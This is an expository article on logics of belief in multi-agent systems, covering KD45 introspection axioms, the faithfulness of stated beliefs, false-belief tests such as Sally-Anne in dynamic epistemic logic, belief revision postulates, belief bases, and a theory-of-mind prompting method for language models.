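# Logics of fallible belief in multi-agent systems and the fidelity of stated beliefs

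## What it is to believe, to be wrong, and to say what one believes

Epistemic logic is the branch of philosophical logic that studies knowledge and belief. The part about belief is also called doxastic logic, from the Greek word for belief. Medieval philosophers already argued over some of its principles. The modern subject began with G. H. von Wright's work of 1951 and took its present shape in 1962, when Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* interpreted both in terms of possible worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), computer scientists and economists now develop the field together with philosophers. Much of their work describes groups of agents (people, programs or machines) that have beliefs about the world and about one another.

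Suppose an agent announces "I believe the lamp is on". A hearer might conclude that the agent has this belief, or that the lamp is on. These conclusions need quite different assumptions, which can be written down in the logic of belief.

### Worlds and arrows

A possible world is a way things might be that settles every fact under discussion, including what the agents believe. An agent usually cannot tell which world is the actual one, and it considers some worlds possible and rules out the rest. Logicians record this with an accessibility relation, a set of arrows from each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. A Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, consists of a set of worlds, a set of arrows for each agent, and a list of the basic facts at each world.

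For any sentence p, Bp means "the agent believes p". Bp is true at a world if p is true at every world that the agent's arrows point to from there. Knowledge, Kp, is defined the same way but with its own arrows, which must include one from every world to itself.

Suppose a lamp is off in the actual world, w, and on in another world, v. At w the agent considers only v possible (perhaps it switched the lamp on an hour ago and the bulb has since failed), so an arrow runs from w to v. At v it also considers only v possible, so an arrow runs from v to itself. Let p be "the lamp is on". The only arrow from w leads to v, where p is true, so Bp is true at w, which means the agent believes there that the lamp is on. This belief is false because p is false at w.

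The error is possible because no arrow runs from w to w, so the agent has ruled out the world it is in. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, use a simpler single-agent model that makes this clear. Instead of arrows, it has a set W of worlds and a subset W′ of worlds that the agent considers possible. The agent believes whatever is true in every world in W′, but the actual world need not be in W′. For the lamp, W contains w and v, while W′ contains only v.

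With several agents, we need arrows again, one set for each agent. If we add an onlooker who can see the lamp, the onlooker considers only w possible at w and only v possible at v. At w, the onlooker correctly believes that the lamp is off and that the agent believes it is on. The agent's mistake about the lamp also makes it wrong about what the onlooker believes. At w, the agent considers only v possible, and at v the onlooker believes the lamp is on, so the agent believes that the onlooker believes this.

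### The standard axioms

Under the definition so far, an agent with no arrows would believe everything, including contradictions, because there would be no world at which any of its beliefs failed. Logicians exclude such cases by putting conditions on the arrows, and each condition matches an axiom. The table gives the usual list, as in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015). The sign ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The K in "axiom K" does not refer to the knowledge operator.

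| Axiom | Formula | Meaning | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | An agent that believes p, and believes that p implies q, believes q | None |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | An agent never believes both a sentence and its negation | Serial: at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | Positive introspection: an agent that believes p believes that it does | Transitive: arrows from x to y and from y to z bring one from x to z |
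| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | Negative introspection: an agent that does not believe p believes that it does not | Euclidean: arrows from x to y and from x to z bring one from y to z |
| T | Kp → p | Truth, for knowledge only: what an agent knows is so | Reflexive: every world has an arrow to itself |

Axioms K, D, 4 and 5 together give KD45, the standard logic of belief. The lamp model, which has only two arrows, meets all its conditions but fails T at w. Replacing D with T gives S5, the usual logic of knowledge. Its arrows are reflexive and Euclidean, so they sort the worlds into groups whose members the agent cannot tell apart. The actual world always belongs to the group that the agent is considering, so S5 knowledge cannot be false. A KD45 agent can have false beliefs because D, which is weaker than T, requires only that its beliefs be consistent.

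*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, a 2024 paper on agents that reason about themselves, describes KD45 as "perhaps the most dominant formalization of doxastic logic". KD45 is still in use. *Mind the Perspective* (2026), which presents a method for working out what characters in a situation believe, includes a proof that beliefs, as it defines them, satisfy all four KD45 axioms.

Modelling belief with possible worlds introduces one idealisation, called logical omniscience. A logical truth holds at every world, including every world the agent considers possible, so the agent believes it. By axiom K, the agent also believes every consequence of what it believes. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues observe that if such an agent knew today's date and the rules of the calendar, it would know what day of the week 26 July 5018 will be. It would also know the prime factors of any large number, and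 much of cryptography depends on real agents being unable to work those out.

Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to avoid omniscience. A modeller can list the sentences that the agent believes (usually called explicit beliefs), or require that the agent be aware of a sentence before it can believe it. The modeller can also let an algorithm answer "Yes", "No" or "?" when asked about a sentence, or admit "impossible" worlds in which the laws of logic fail. All four avoid omniscience, but in their most general form they leave nothing valid beyond ordinary propositional logic, so both introspection axioms are lost too.

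### Why a KD45 agent cannot misjudge its own beliefs

Losing introspection removes two guarantees. Axioms 4 and 5 ensure that an agent believes that it holds the beliefs it holds and that it lacks the ones it lacks. Together with D, they also ensure that whatever the agent believes about its own beliefs is correct.

Suppose the agent believes that it believes p, but does not believe p. Then axiom 5 gives B¬Bp, so the agent believes both Bp and ¬Bp, which axiom D rules out. Therefore BBp implies Bp.

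Now suppose the agent believes that it does not believe p, but in fact does. Axiom 4 gives BBp, and again it believes both Bp and ¬Bp. So B¬Bp implies ¬Bp. Writing ↔ for "if and only if", the results are

BBp ↔ Bp and B¬Bp ↔ ¬Bp.

*The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada, 2026) proves a lemma that explains this in terms of arrows. If an arrow runs from w to v in a KD45 model, then every sentence of the form "the agent believes q" has the same truth value at w and at v. Transitivity ensures that whatever the agent believes at w it also believes at v, and the Euclidean condition ensures the converse. The worlds an agent considers possible can therefore differ from the actual world in facts about lamps, weather and other people, but never in what the agent itself believes. In the lamp model, p is true only at v, while Bp is true at both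 worlds.

A speaker is sincere if it says what it takes itself to believe. A sincere "I believe p" therefore requires BBp, which implies Bp by the first equivalence. A stated belief is faithful, or has fidelity, if it matches the belief the speaker actually holds, whether or not that belief is true. Every sincere statement of belief by a KD45 agent is therefore faithful, but this is an assumption built into the model's axioms, not a discovery about any speaker. A sincere and faithful statement of belief in p also doesn't imply that p is true, as when the agent at w says that it believes the lamp is on.

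The same equivalences explain an oddity that G. E. Moore pointed out in the 1940s. "It is raining but I do not believe it" may well be true, yet nobody can coherently assert it. Hintikka's explanation was that the speaker cannot believe it. In KD45, a speaker who believed the whole sentence would believe that it is raining and also believe that they do not believe this. By the second equivalence, they would then not believe that it is raining, which is a contradiction. Somebody else can coherently say the same thing about the speaker.

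There are good reasons to doubt that real agents are like this, and negative introspection is criticized most. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues ask whether a reader who had never heard of Moore's paradox knew, before opening their book, that she did not know what it was. Positive introspection has critics too. Páez (2020), in *Moore's Paradox and the logic of belief*, gives the example of Mary, who believes that it is raining but does not believe that she believes it. He argues that believing p is one mental state and believing that one believes p is a further state, which may not occur. He replaces axiom 4 with the weaker principle Bp → ¬B¬Bp, on which someone who believes p does not believe that she doesn't, and he shows that Hintikka's explanation of Moore's sentence still works with this weaker principle.

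How much this counts against KD45 depends on what B means. If a belief is an episode in someone's mind, Páez seems right. If B only represents which worlds an agent's information rules out, introspection requires no second episode. Full introspection is then a natural idealisation for the perfectly rational players of game theory, but for few other agents.

The fidelity of "I believe p" is secured by axiom 5, which is unpopular. Hintikka accepted axiom 4 but rejected 5, so the standard system closest to his view of belief is KD4, which allows the following case. At a world u, the agent considers two worlds possible: x, where the lamp is off, and y, where it is on. At both x and y, it considers only y possible. The agent does not believe at u that the lamp is on, because it considers x possible there. But at both x and y it does believe that the lamp is on, so at u it believes that it believes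 this. If asked at u, it would sincerely report a belief that it does not have. The arrows between worlds are serial and transitive, as KD4 requires. Only the Euclidean condition, which corresponds to axiom 5, excludes the case, because it would require an arrow from x to itself.

Suppose an agent has S5 knowledge and KD45 belief, and believes whatever it knows. Such an agent is never wrong when it believes that it knows something, a result the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Voorbraak in 1993. If it believed that it knew p but did not know p, then by negative introspection for knowledge it would know that it did not know p. It would therefore believe this too, making its beliefs inconsistent, which KD45 rules out. If the agent also satisfies a principle of conviction, so that whenever it believes p it believes that it knows p, then all its beliefs are knowledge and it cannot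 be wrong about anything. A model of fallible agents has to give up at least one of these assumptions.

### Four gaps between a fact and a hearer

Four gaps can open between a fact and what a hearer ends up believing about it. The speaker's belief may not match the world (accuracy). Its belief about its own beliefs may be wrong (self-knowledge). What it says may differ from what it takes itself to believe (sincerity). The hearer may not believe what the speaker says, or may believe something else because of it (trust). KD45 allows the accuracy gap and rules out the self-knowledge gap by assumption. It does not cover sincerity or trust, because its language describes beliefs but cannot represent what agents say.

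Fidelity depends on both self-knowledge and sincerity. If a speaker's statement "I believe p" is unfaithful, that alone does not show whether the speaker lied or was mistaken about its own beliefs. The same problem arises when language models report on their own states. Philosophers have mostly assumed that people know their own beliefs well, and have concentrated on sincerity.

Augustine held in *On Lying*, written about AD 395, that someone can say a false thing without lying if he thinks it true, and can lie by saying a true thing he thinks false, because lying depends on whether the words match the speaker's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives an example of each. In the first, George tells Hillary that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. He believes this, but the enemy has none, so his statement is faithful but false.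 The second comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which guards ask Pablo Ibbieta, a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that he is hiding in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, so Ibbieta's statement is unfaithful but true.

A fact-checker would have judged Ibbieta's statement true and George's false. Checking a statement against the world tests its accuracy, and the result is evidence about fidelity only if we also assume something about what the speaker was in a position to believe.

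A hearer can trust a speaker's reliability or sincerity, and can trust one without the other. A hearer who trusts the speaker's reliability is disposed to believe what the speaker says, while trust in sincerity alone leads the hearer to believe only that the speaker believes it. The encyclopedia describes a crime boss, Maximilian, who tells a henchman that there are no informants in the organisation, though he secretly thinks the henchman is one. Maximilian wants the henchman to think that Maximilian believes there are no informants, since trying to persuade the henchman that there are none would be futile. For the plan to work, the henchman must trust Maximilian's sincerity but need not trust his reliability.

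A faithful and true statement can also mislead a trusting hearer. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen Valentino, her former boyfriend, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before.

When a hearer distrusts the speaker, a false statement that the speaker does not believe can give the hearer a true belief. In the English text on Bible Hub, Augustine imagines a man who knows that robbers are waiting on a certain road and fears for a traveller who he knows will not believe him. The man tells the traveller that there are no robbers there, and the traveller, taking him for a liar, keeps off the road. Augustine adds the opposite case, of a man who truthfully warns a distrustful traveller about the robbers so that he will walk into them.

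## The Sally–Anne test and the correction of a false belief

Augustine's man can keep the traveller off the road only because he can work out what the traveller will believe. Psychologists test this ability in children with a story about Sally and Anne. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally believes the marble is.

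The right answer is that Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see the marble being moved to the box. Experiments published in 1983 and 1985 found that children under four have difficulty with such questions, as do older autistic children. A child who answers "in the box" has given the marble's real position instead of Sally's belief. Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing*, notes that experimenters often also ask where the marble really is. Otherwise, a child who wrongly thought it was still in the basket could pass by reporting their own belief.

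If Sally said "I believe the marble is in the basket", her statement would be faithful to her belief, but the belief would be false. A hearer who knew the story would learn nothing about the marble from her statement, but could use it to predict where she would look.

To pass the test, a child must believe that the marble is not in the basket and also believe that Sally believes it is. Bolander shows that this would be impossible under either of two simple principles: that you share every belief you attribute to someone else, or that you attribute all your own beliefs to everyone else. In both cases, the child's two beliefs lead to a contradiction, which axiom D excludes.

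### Modelling the story

Bolander uses dynamic epistemic logic, which adds events to the worlds and arrows of a Kripke model. An event model has possible events in place of worlds. Each event has a precondition and may change some facts, and an agent's arrows run from an event to the events the agent thinks may be happening. Product update gives the result of an action by pairing each world with each event whose precondition is true there. An agent has an arrow from one pair to another if it had arrows from the first world to the second and from the first event to the second.

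Let p be "the marble is in the basket", and write Bₛ for Sally's beliefs and Bₐ for Anne's.

1. Sally puts the marble in the basket while Anne watches. There is one world, where p is true, and both agents have an arrow from it to itself.
2. Sally leaves. Nobody's beliefs about the marble change.
3. Anne moves the marble. The event model has two events, the move (which makes p false) and a second event in which nothing happens. Anne's arrow from the move leads back to the move, while Sally's leads to the second event. The update therefore gives two worlds: the actual world w, where p is false, and another world v, where p is true. At w, Anne considers only w possible and Sally considers only v possible. At v, both consider only v possible.
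4. Sally returns but has not yet looked for the marble, so nothing changes.

The worlds and arrows are the same as in the lamp model, with Sally as the mistaken agent and Anne as the onlooker. At w, Sally falsely believes p, and Anne correctly believes that Sally believes p (BₐBₛp).

In a second-order version, Sally leaves but secretly watches the room, and the child has to say where Anne expects her to look. The answer is still the basket, but the false belief is now Anne's, because she doesn't realise that Sally knows where the marble is. Buckingham, Scheutz and colleagues found in *Action Language mA∗ with Higher-Order Action Observability* (2024) that mA∗, an established formalism, gets this version wrong. In mA∗, a modeller writes short statements such as "Sally observes the move if she is watching", and a program can build the event model from them. An early version of the language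 appeared in *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015).

The original mA∗ determines who observes an action once, at the actual world, and treats the result as common knowledge. Sally is in fact watching, so Anne comes to believe that Sally knows about the move. Buckingham and colleagues instead determine the observers separately at each world. In the only world Anne considers possible, Sally is not watching, so she misses the move and still believes p. Anne therefore falsely believes that Sally believes p (BₐBₛp), which is the correct result.

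Bolander's own solution puts conditions on the arrows of the event model, so that Sally has a given arrow only if she is watching. *Recent Improvements to Action Language mA* (Son, 2024) compares the two methods. Conditions on arrows reduce the number of events needed, but a program has to check the conditions whenever it computes a result. *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Dissing and Bolander, 2020) describes a humanoid robot that reasons about other agents' beliefs in this logic.

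### Why deleting worlds fails

Suppose Sally now opens the box and sees the marble. In the simplest account of learning, she deletes every world that conflicts with what she has seen, along with the arrows to it. This would work well if she were merely unsure and considered both positions possible, because she would be left with the right one. But she considered only v, so deleting it leaves her with no world she considers possible.

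No arrow of hers now leaves w, so she believes every proposition, including both that the marble is in the box and that it is in the basket. Axiom D therefore fails. Axioms 4 and 5 still hold, because they require an arrow only between worlds that other arrows already link, and deletion removes an arrow only when it removes a world at one end.

S5 knowledge does not have this problem, because the agent always considers the actual world possible and a true observation never deletes that world. So deletion fails only when an agent has a false belief to correct.

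Once D is lost, an agent can also be wrong about its own beliefs. With no arrows, Sally believes everything, including both p and that she does not believe p, so she could sincerely deny a belief that she has. She also believes the negation of p, so even if she faithfully reported "I believe p", a hearer could not use the report to predict how she will act.

The problem does not arise in Bolander's stories because nobody announces anything to Sally, though Bolander notes that a truthful announcement from Anne would leave Sally with inconsistent beliefs. More generally, as Engesser, Herzig and Perrotin (2024) note in *Towards Epistemic-Doxastic Planning with Observation and Revision*, if an agent with a false belief senses the truth, product update produces a model that is no longer KD45.

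### Ranking worlds by plausibility

One repair is to let Sally keep the worlds she disbelieves. In conditional doxastic logic, which Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets set out in 2008, each agent ranks worlds from more to less plausible. An agent's range is the set of worlds that its ranking connects to the actual one, and the agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds in that range. The logic also has conditional beliefs, written B^ψ φ and read "the agent believes φ given ψ". Such a belief holds when, among the worlds in the agent's range where ψ is true, φ is true in all the most plausible ones.

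For Sally, v is the more plausible world and w the less plausible one. She believes p because p is true at v. When she sees the marble in the box, v drops out and w becomes the most plausible world left, so she now believes that the marble is in the box. An agent's range always includes the actual world, however low it ranks, so a true observation cannot leave the agent with nothing. (False information from a speaker offers no such guarantee.)

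The drawback is that somebody has to supply the ranking in advance. Suppose Sally looks in the basket first and finds it empty. She will then think the marble is in the box or in Anne's pocket, depending on which of these worlds ranks higher, and the story doesn't specify the ranking.

*Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs* (Zhang and Williams, 2023) applies this logic to a robot that prepares a drink with a person. Coffee has to go in the mug and juice in the glass, but the person thinks either container will do. In the robot's model, the person considers a world without this constraint more plausible. The robot can explain the constraint, or wait for the person to choose a drink and fetch the matching container.

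### Adding arrows in mA∗

mA∗ keeps ordinary arrows and changes the update instead. In its 2022 version, before an agent observes something it disbelieves, the update removes all the agent's arrows from the actual world and adds a single arrow from that world to itself. This restores consistency, but the agent learns far too much. An agent that considers only the actual world possible is right about every fact, so when Sally opened the box, she would also learn every fact unrelated to its contents.

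Son presents a new product update that makes the correction after the action, in two steps. When none of the worlds an agent considered possible has survived, the first step adds an arrow from the new world to itself. With this step alone, the agent can still learn too much. In Son's example, agent C wrongly believes that a box is shut and does not know whether the coin inside shows heads or tails. When another agent announces that the box is open, C also learns that the coin shows heads, even though the announcement was only about the box.

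The second step adds arrows between two worlds if both needed the first step and C's old arrows connected them indirectly. C then considers both heads and tails possible, as it should. With both steps, the actions of mA∗ always turn one KD45 model into another, so D no longer fails.

Son also describes a case in which the new update gives the wrong result. Suppose C falsely believes that the box is shut and correctly believes that the coin shows heads. C gives up both beliefs after the announcement, even though it has nothing to do with the coin. Son concludes that the second step needs to apply more selectively.

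### Tracking what each agent has seen

Engesser and colleagues compute the effects of actions without arrows. For each agent and each fact, they record whether the agent has a true belief about the fact and whether it has a "mere" belief, one that does not amount to knowledge. An agent whose belief is true but not mere observes the fact. A belief that is both true and mere is a lucky belief, and one that is mere but not true is a false belief. An agent with neither a true nor a mere belief has no belief about the fact.

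At first Sally observes the marble. When she leaves, her belief about where it is remains true only by luck, and when Anne moves the marble, the belief becomes false. If Sally then looks through the window, the action "start observing" makes her belief true and no longer a mere belief. This correction makes two changes to a list and deletes no possible worlds. If Anne doesn't notice Sally at the window, she still thinks Sally has a false belief. If she does notice, that observation corrects her belief about Sally too.

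This simplicity helps in planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, such as giving one agent a false belief while keeping another agent's beliefs correct. With unrestricted dynamic epistemic logic, the problem is undecidable, so no program can always tell whether a plan exists. Engesser and colleagues allow only beliefs about facts and beliefs about other agents' beliefs about facts. They prove that deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, meaning that it can be done with memory polynomial in the size of the problem and is as hard as any other problem for which this is true. Classical planning, which does not model beliefs, has the same complexity.

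This result relies on the strong assumptions that agents never forget and that they gain beliefs only by observing, so Sally cannot learn where the marble is by being told. The language also cannot express a case in which Anne sees that Sally is not watching but is unsure what Sally believes. To see that Sally is not watching, Anne has to observe both entries for Sally, which reveal whether Sally's belief is lucky, false or missing.

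### Which postulates survive

These repairs differ in which of Sally's other beliefs survive the correction. For a single agent, the usual standard is the eight AGM postulates from 1985, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) restates them for Kripke models with several agents, where a revision makes one agent believe a plain fact.

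The Success postulate requires the agent to believe the fact afterwards. Inclusion and Vacuity together require that, if the fact is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the agent adds it and its consequences and changes nothing else. Consistency is split into two postulates. One requires the revised agent to end up with consistent beliefs, and the other requires that the revision not make any other agent's beliefs inconsistent. The remaining postulates concern logical closure, equivalent pieces of news and conjunctions.

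All of these postulates can hold together. Thielscher and Son prove this with "full-meet" revision, which adds the new belief if it is consistent with what the agent already believes. If it is not, the operator discards everybody's beliefs and adds the new one to a model in which agents believe only logical truths about the world. Under this operator, Anne forgets where the marble is when Sally finds it in the box. The postulates permit this because, when a new belief contradicts the agent's beliefs, they limit what agents may come to believe but not what other agents may lose, so satisfying them is a fairly weak reason to recommend an operator.

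Thielscher and Son also define a milder operator. If the news is consistent with the agent's beliefs, the operator deletes worlds as before. If not, it keeps every world the agent considered and changes the facts in each just enough to make the news true, so Sally's basket world becomes a box world. Other agents' beliefs about plain facts don't change.

The table shows their results for two revisions in a row. The first four postulates come from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's 1997 work. For the milder operator, the results on DP1 and DP2 cover only news that a single basic fact is true or that it is false.

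| Postulate | Requirement | Full-meet | Milder operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If the second belief implies the first, the first revision makes no difference | Yes | Under an extra condition |
| DP2 | If the second belief contradicts the first, the first revision makes no difference | In one direction only | Under an extra condition |
| DP3 | The first belief survives if the second revision alone would have produced it | Yes | Yes |
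| DP4 | The first agent does not come to believe the opposite unless the second revision alone would have that effect | Yes | If that agent starts out consistent |
| Independence | The first belief survives unless the second revision alone would make that agent believe the opposite | No | If that agent starts out consistent |

Full-meet revision fails DP2 because it starts afresh when new information contradicts current beliefs. Suppose Sally has no idea where the marble is. If she learns that it is in the box, Anne's beliefs do not change. If she first comes to believe that it is in the basket and then that it is in the box, the contradiction erases Anne's beliefs as well.

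Thielscher and Son state that the milder operator satisfies all the AGM postulates, and that a third operator, which edits worlds whether or not the new information fits, satisfies every postulate, including those in the table. This seems too strong. Suppose Sally believes that the marble is in the basket, does not know whether the window is open, and believes that the room is cold exactly when the window is open (this is her opinion, not a constraint in the model). She considers two worlds possible: in one the window is open and the room is cold, and in the other the window is closed and the room is warm.

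If she learns that the marble is in the box, both operators move it there in both worlds. If she then learns that the window is open, deleting the closed-window world leaves her believing that the room is cold. But if she learns both facts together, both operators edit both worlds, and one world becomes a warm room with an open window, so she does not come to believe that the room is cold. Subexpansion, one of the AGM postulates about conjunctions, requires her to believe it.

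The new postulates also do not constrain beliefs about beliefs, so a revision could satisfy all of them and still give the wrong answer when Sally secretly watches. Thielscher and Son leave postulates for such nested beliefs to future work.

### Perspectives for language models

RecToM, the method in *Mind the Perspective*, applies similar ideas to language models that answer questions about stories. A language model first turns each sentence into a symbolic event, and a program lists the facts that hold after each event. To answer "Where does Elizabeth think Isabella thinks the melon is?", RecToM goes through the story from Elizabeth's perspective, copying the facts at moments she can observe and carrying forward her last beliefs through moments she cannot. It then builds Isabella's perspective in the same way, but from Elizabeth's perspective instead of the true story. The last list of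 facts in that perspective gives the answer.

Correction is easy here because a new observation overwrites the old entry. A list never contains both a fact and its negation, which gives axiom D. Axioms 4 and 5 hold because building Elizabeth's perspective from her own perspective changes nothing. But RecToM treats any fact missing from the list as false, so in effect each character considers only one world possible. This is a much narrower kind of belief than KD45 allows, because a character can be wrong about a fact but never undecided about it.

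RecToM was tested on 400 questions from Hi-ToM, a benchmark with up to four levels of nested belief, and on 324 questions from FanToM, in which characters join and leave conversations. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for RecToM and for the best of three other prompting methods.

| Language model | Hi-ToM, best other | Hi-ToM, RecToM | FanToM, best other | FanToM, RecToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
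| GPT-5.4 | 90.25 | 100 | 93.21 | 97.53 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.25 | 98.50 | 85.49 | 91.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.75 | 100 | 86.11 | 89.81 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 83.75 | 99.50 | 77.78 | 86.11 |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, GPT-5.4 correctly answered every Hi-ToM question about the actual facts but only 60% of those with two levels of belief. It already scored 99% on a third benchmark, Big-ToM, which asks about only one level of belief, and RecToM raised this to 99.5%.

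The lists of facts account for much of the gain. Without them, RecToM's score on Hi-ToM fell by between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the model. The score fell by at most 1.5 points when the language model, rather than a fixed rule, updated the lists. But with GPT-5.4, RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per Hi-ToM question, compared with 600 for plain step-by-step reasoning.

The KD45 proof covers how RecToM builds perspectives, but the language model still has to determine who observed what, and most of the remaining errors come from that step. In FanToM, for instance, models sometimes treated a character who arrived for the end of a conversation as having heard all of it. The benchmarks also specify the rules for who can see what, which ordinary conversation does not. They test reasoning about characters in a story, which is a different task from separating a user's stated belief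 from the facts.

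## Belief bases and the difference between stored and derived beliefs

In RecToM's lists, every missing fact counts as false, but a list of beliefs can also leave missing facts open. In *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, Lorini (2018) gives every agent a list of sentences (its belief base, or store) and computes from it which worlds the agent considers possible. In a Kripke model, by contrast, the modeller supplies the arrows between worlds, and nothing in the model explains where they come from.

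### From stored sentences to possible worlds

Lorini's version of a possible world is a state, made up of a store of sentences for each agent and a list of the basic facts that are true. The stored sentences can be about the world or about agents' stores. For instance, Anne's store could contain "Sally has stored that the marble is in the basket".

An agent explicitly believes a sentence if that exact sentence is in its store. Its implicit beliefs also depend on the context, the set of states compatible with what the agents commonly believe (their common ground). The agent considers a state possible if it is in the context and every sentence in the agent's store is true there, and it implicitly believes whatever is true in all such states.

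Implicit belief works like B in a Kripke model, including its logical omniscience. Lorini (2019), in *Exploiting Belief Bases for Building Rich Epistemic Structures*, proves that belief bases and Kripke models make the same sentences about belief valid. Explicit belief has very little logic of its own, since an agent can store two sentences without storing their conjunction, or store a sentence without storing an equivalent one.

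Suppose a building robot stores "the door is locked" and "if the door is locked, the room is safe". In fact the door is open, the room is not safe and the window is shut. The agents have no common ground, so the context contains every state.

| Sentence | True? | Explicit belief? | Implicit belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | No | Yes | Yes |
| If the door is locked, the room is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
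| The room is safe | No | No | Yes |
| The door is locked and the room is safe | No | No | Yes |
| The window is shut | Yes | No | No |

The rule in the second row counts as true because, in this logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So the robot has one false explicit belief, and it derives further false beliefs from that belief and a true rule.

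If someone asks the robot "Do you believe the room is safe?", a program that looks for the sentence in the store will answer "no", while a program that derives consequences will answer "yes". The first answer is faithful only to the robot's stored beliefs, and the second only to its derived beliefs. A guard who hears "no" may expect the robot to keep watching the room, when one step of inference could lead it to leave. An engineer who hears "yes" may search the store for a sentence that isn't there.

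It would be more useful if the robot also gave its reasons. *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments* (Lorini, 2025) defines an argument for a conclusion as a consistent set of stored sentences that implies the conclusion, with no sentence that could be removed without losing that implication. The robot's two sentences form an argument that the room is safe. Arguments can be useful even when the whole store is inconsistent. In one of Lorini's examples, Ann has an argument that her husband Bob will fix her bicycle tyre and another that he won't. No state satisfies her whole store, so she implicitly believes everything, but each argument is consistent on its own.

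### Saved conclusions and later corrections

Whether the robot has stored its conclusion also matters when it learns something new. If it sees the open door and adds "the door is not locked" to its store without removing anything, no state can satisfy the store. The robot then believes everything, as Sally did when she deleted her only world.

Lorini suggests a method from belief base revision. The agent keeps the new sentence and finds every largest set of old sentences that is consistent with it, then retains only the old sentences that appear in all of these sets. Here there is one such set, which contains the rule. The robot therefore drops "the door is locked" and no longer believes that the room is safe.

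But if the robot had earlier saved "the room is safe" as a separate sentence, it would keep that sentence after the correction, because the sentence is consistent with the door being open. Before the correction, the two versions of the robot would have had the same implicit beliefs about the door and the room.

If the robot learns instead that the room is not safe, it can consistently keep either of its two original sentences but not both. Neither appears in every largest set, so it gives up both, including the true one.

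### Errors in the common ground

An agent can also be wrong when everything in its store is true. Suppose the robot has stored only "the door is locked", and this time the door is locked. The common ground includes the rule that a locked door makes the room safe, and the context contains only states that obey this rule, so the robot implicitly believes that the room is safe. But someone has left the window open, so the room is not safe and the actual state breaks the rule.

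The actual state is therefore outside the context. Lorini's 2018 and 2019 papers allow this because the common ground consists of shared beliefs, which can be false. If the actual state is in the context, and every store is correct at every state in the context, then implicit beliefs are always true and amount to knowledge. The 2025 paper on arguments treats the common ground as common knowledge, so the actual state must be in the context and any false belief must come from an agent's own store.

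### What the robot believes about its own store

In Lorini's 2018 logic, implicit beliefs are closed under implication (axiom K) and consistent (axiom D), and every explicit belief is also an implicit belief. The logic assumes neither introspection axiom. The robot considers possible every state in which its stored sentences are true, including some in which its own store is empty. It therefore implicitly believes that the room is safe without implicitly believing that it believes this.

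An agent can be wrong about its own beliefs. Suppose its store contains "I have stored that the window is shut" but neither contains nor implies "the window is shut". The agent then implicitly believes that it believes the window is shut, though it does not believe explicitly or implicitly that the window is shut. If it sincerely reported believing that the window is shut, the report would be unfaithful.

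*Epistemic Actions*, by Lorini, Perrotin and Schwarzentruber, describes an introspective variant in which an agent considers a state possible only if its own store is the same there as in the actual state. Both introspection axioms then hold for implicit belief. With its original two sentences, the robot can correctly work out that it has stored "the door is locked", that it has not stored "the room is safe", and that "the room is safe" follows from what it has stored.

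However, the variant does not guarantee axiom D. Suppose the robot's store contains the false sentence "I have stored that the window is shut." No state can make that sentence true while leaving the store unchanged, so the robot considers no state possible and believes everything. Introspection therefore makes the robot's beliefs about itself correct only if its store contains no false sentences about what is stored.

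Neither version guarantees introspection for explicit belief, because an agent can store a sentence without storing the fact that it has done so. Full positive introspection would require an infinite store, with "I have stored p", "I have stored that I have stored p" and so on. The 2020 journal version, *Rethinking epistemic logic with belief bases*, includes variants with introspection for explicit belief. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) takes a rival approach and defines explicit knowledge partly by what an agent is aware of. Positive introspection holds there, but an agent explicitly knows that it does not explicitly know a sentence only if it is aware of that sentence.

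These differences matter less when agents reason about each other. *When Do Introspection Axioms Matter for Multi-Agent Epistemic Reasoning?* (Ding and Holliday, 2019) proves that adding both introspection axioms to a logic of belief with axioms K and D yields no new theorems among sentences in which no agent's belief is directly about that same agent's beliefs. The result does not cover sentences such as "I believe that I believe p."

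### Stating everything an agent believes

If the robot reports that it believes the door is locked, a hearer cannot tell what else it believes. Logicians use "only believing" to report everything an agent believes. An agent only believes a sentence if the states it considers possible are exactly the states in the context where that sentence is true. In the original example, the robot only believes that the door is locked and the room is safe. If it also stored "the window is shut", it would still believe that the door is locked and the room is safe, but that would no longer be all it believed.

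*Base-based Model Checking for Multi-Agent Only Believing (long version)* (De Lima, Lorini and Schwarzentruber, 2023) presents a program that checks such claims. Its example is a selection committee with as many members as candidates. Each member votes secretly for one candidate, may not vote for a co-author, and knows which candidates received at least one vote.

In an example with three members, members 1 and 3 vote for candidate 2, and member 2 votes for candidate 3. Each member has written a paper with the candidate of the same number. Candidate 1 received no votes, so member 1 can infer that member 2 chose candidate 3 and member 3 chose candidate 2. Members 2 and 3 cannot tell whether member 1 chose candidate 2 or candidate 3.

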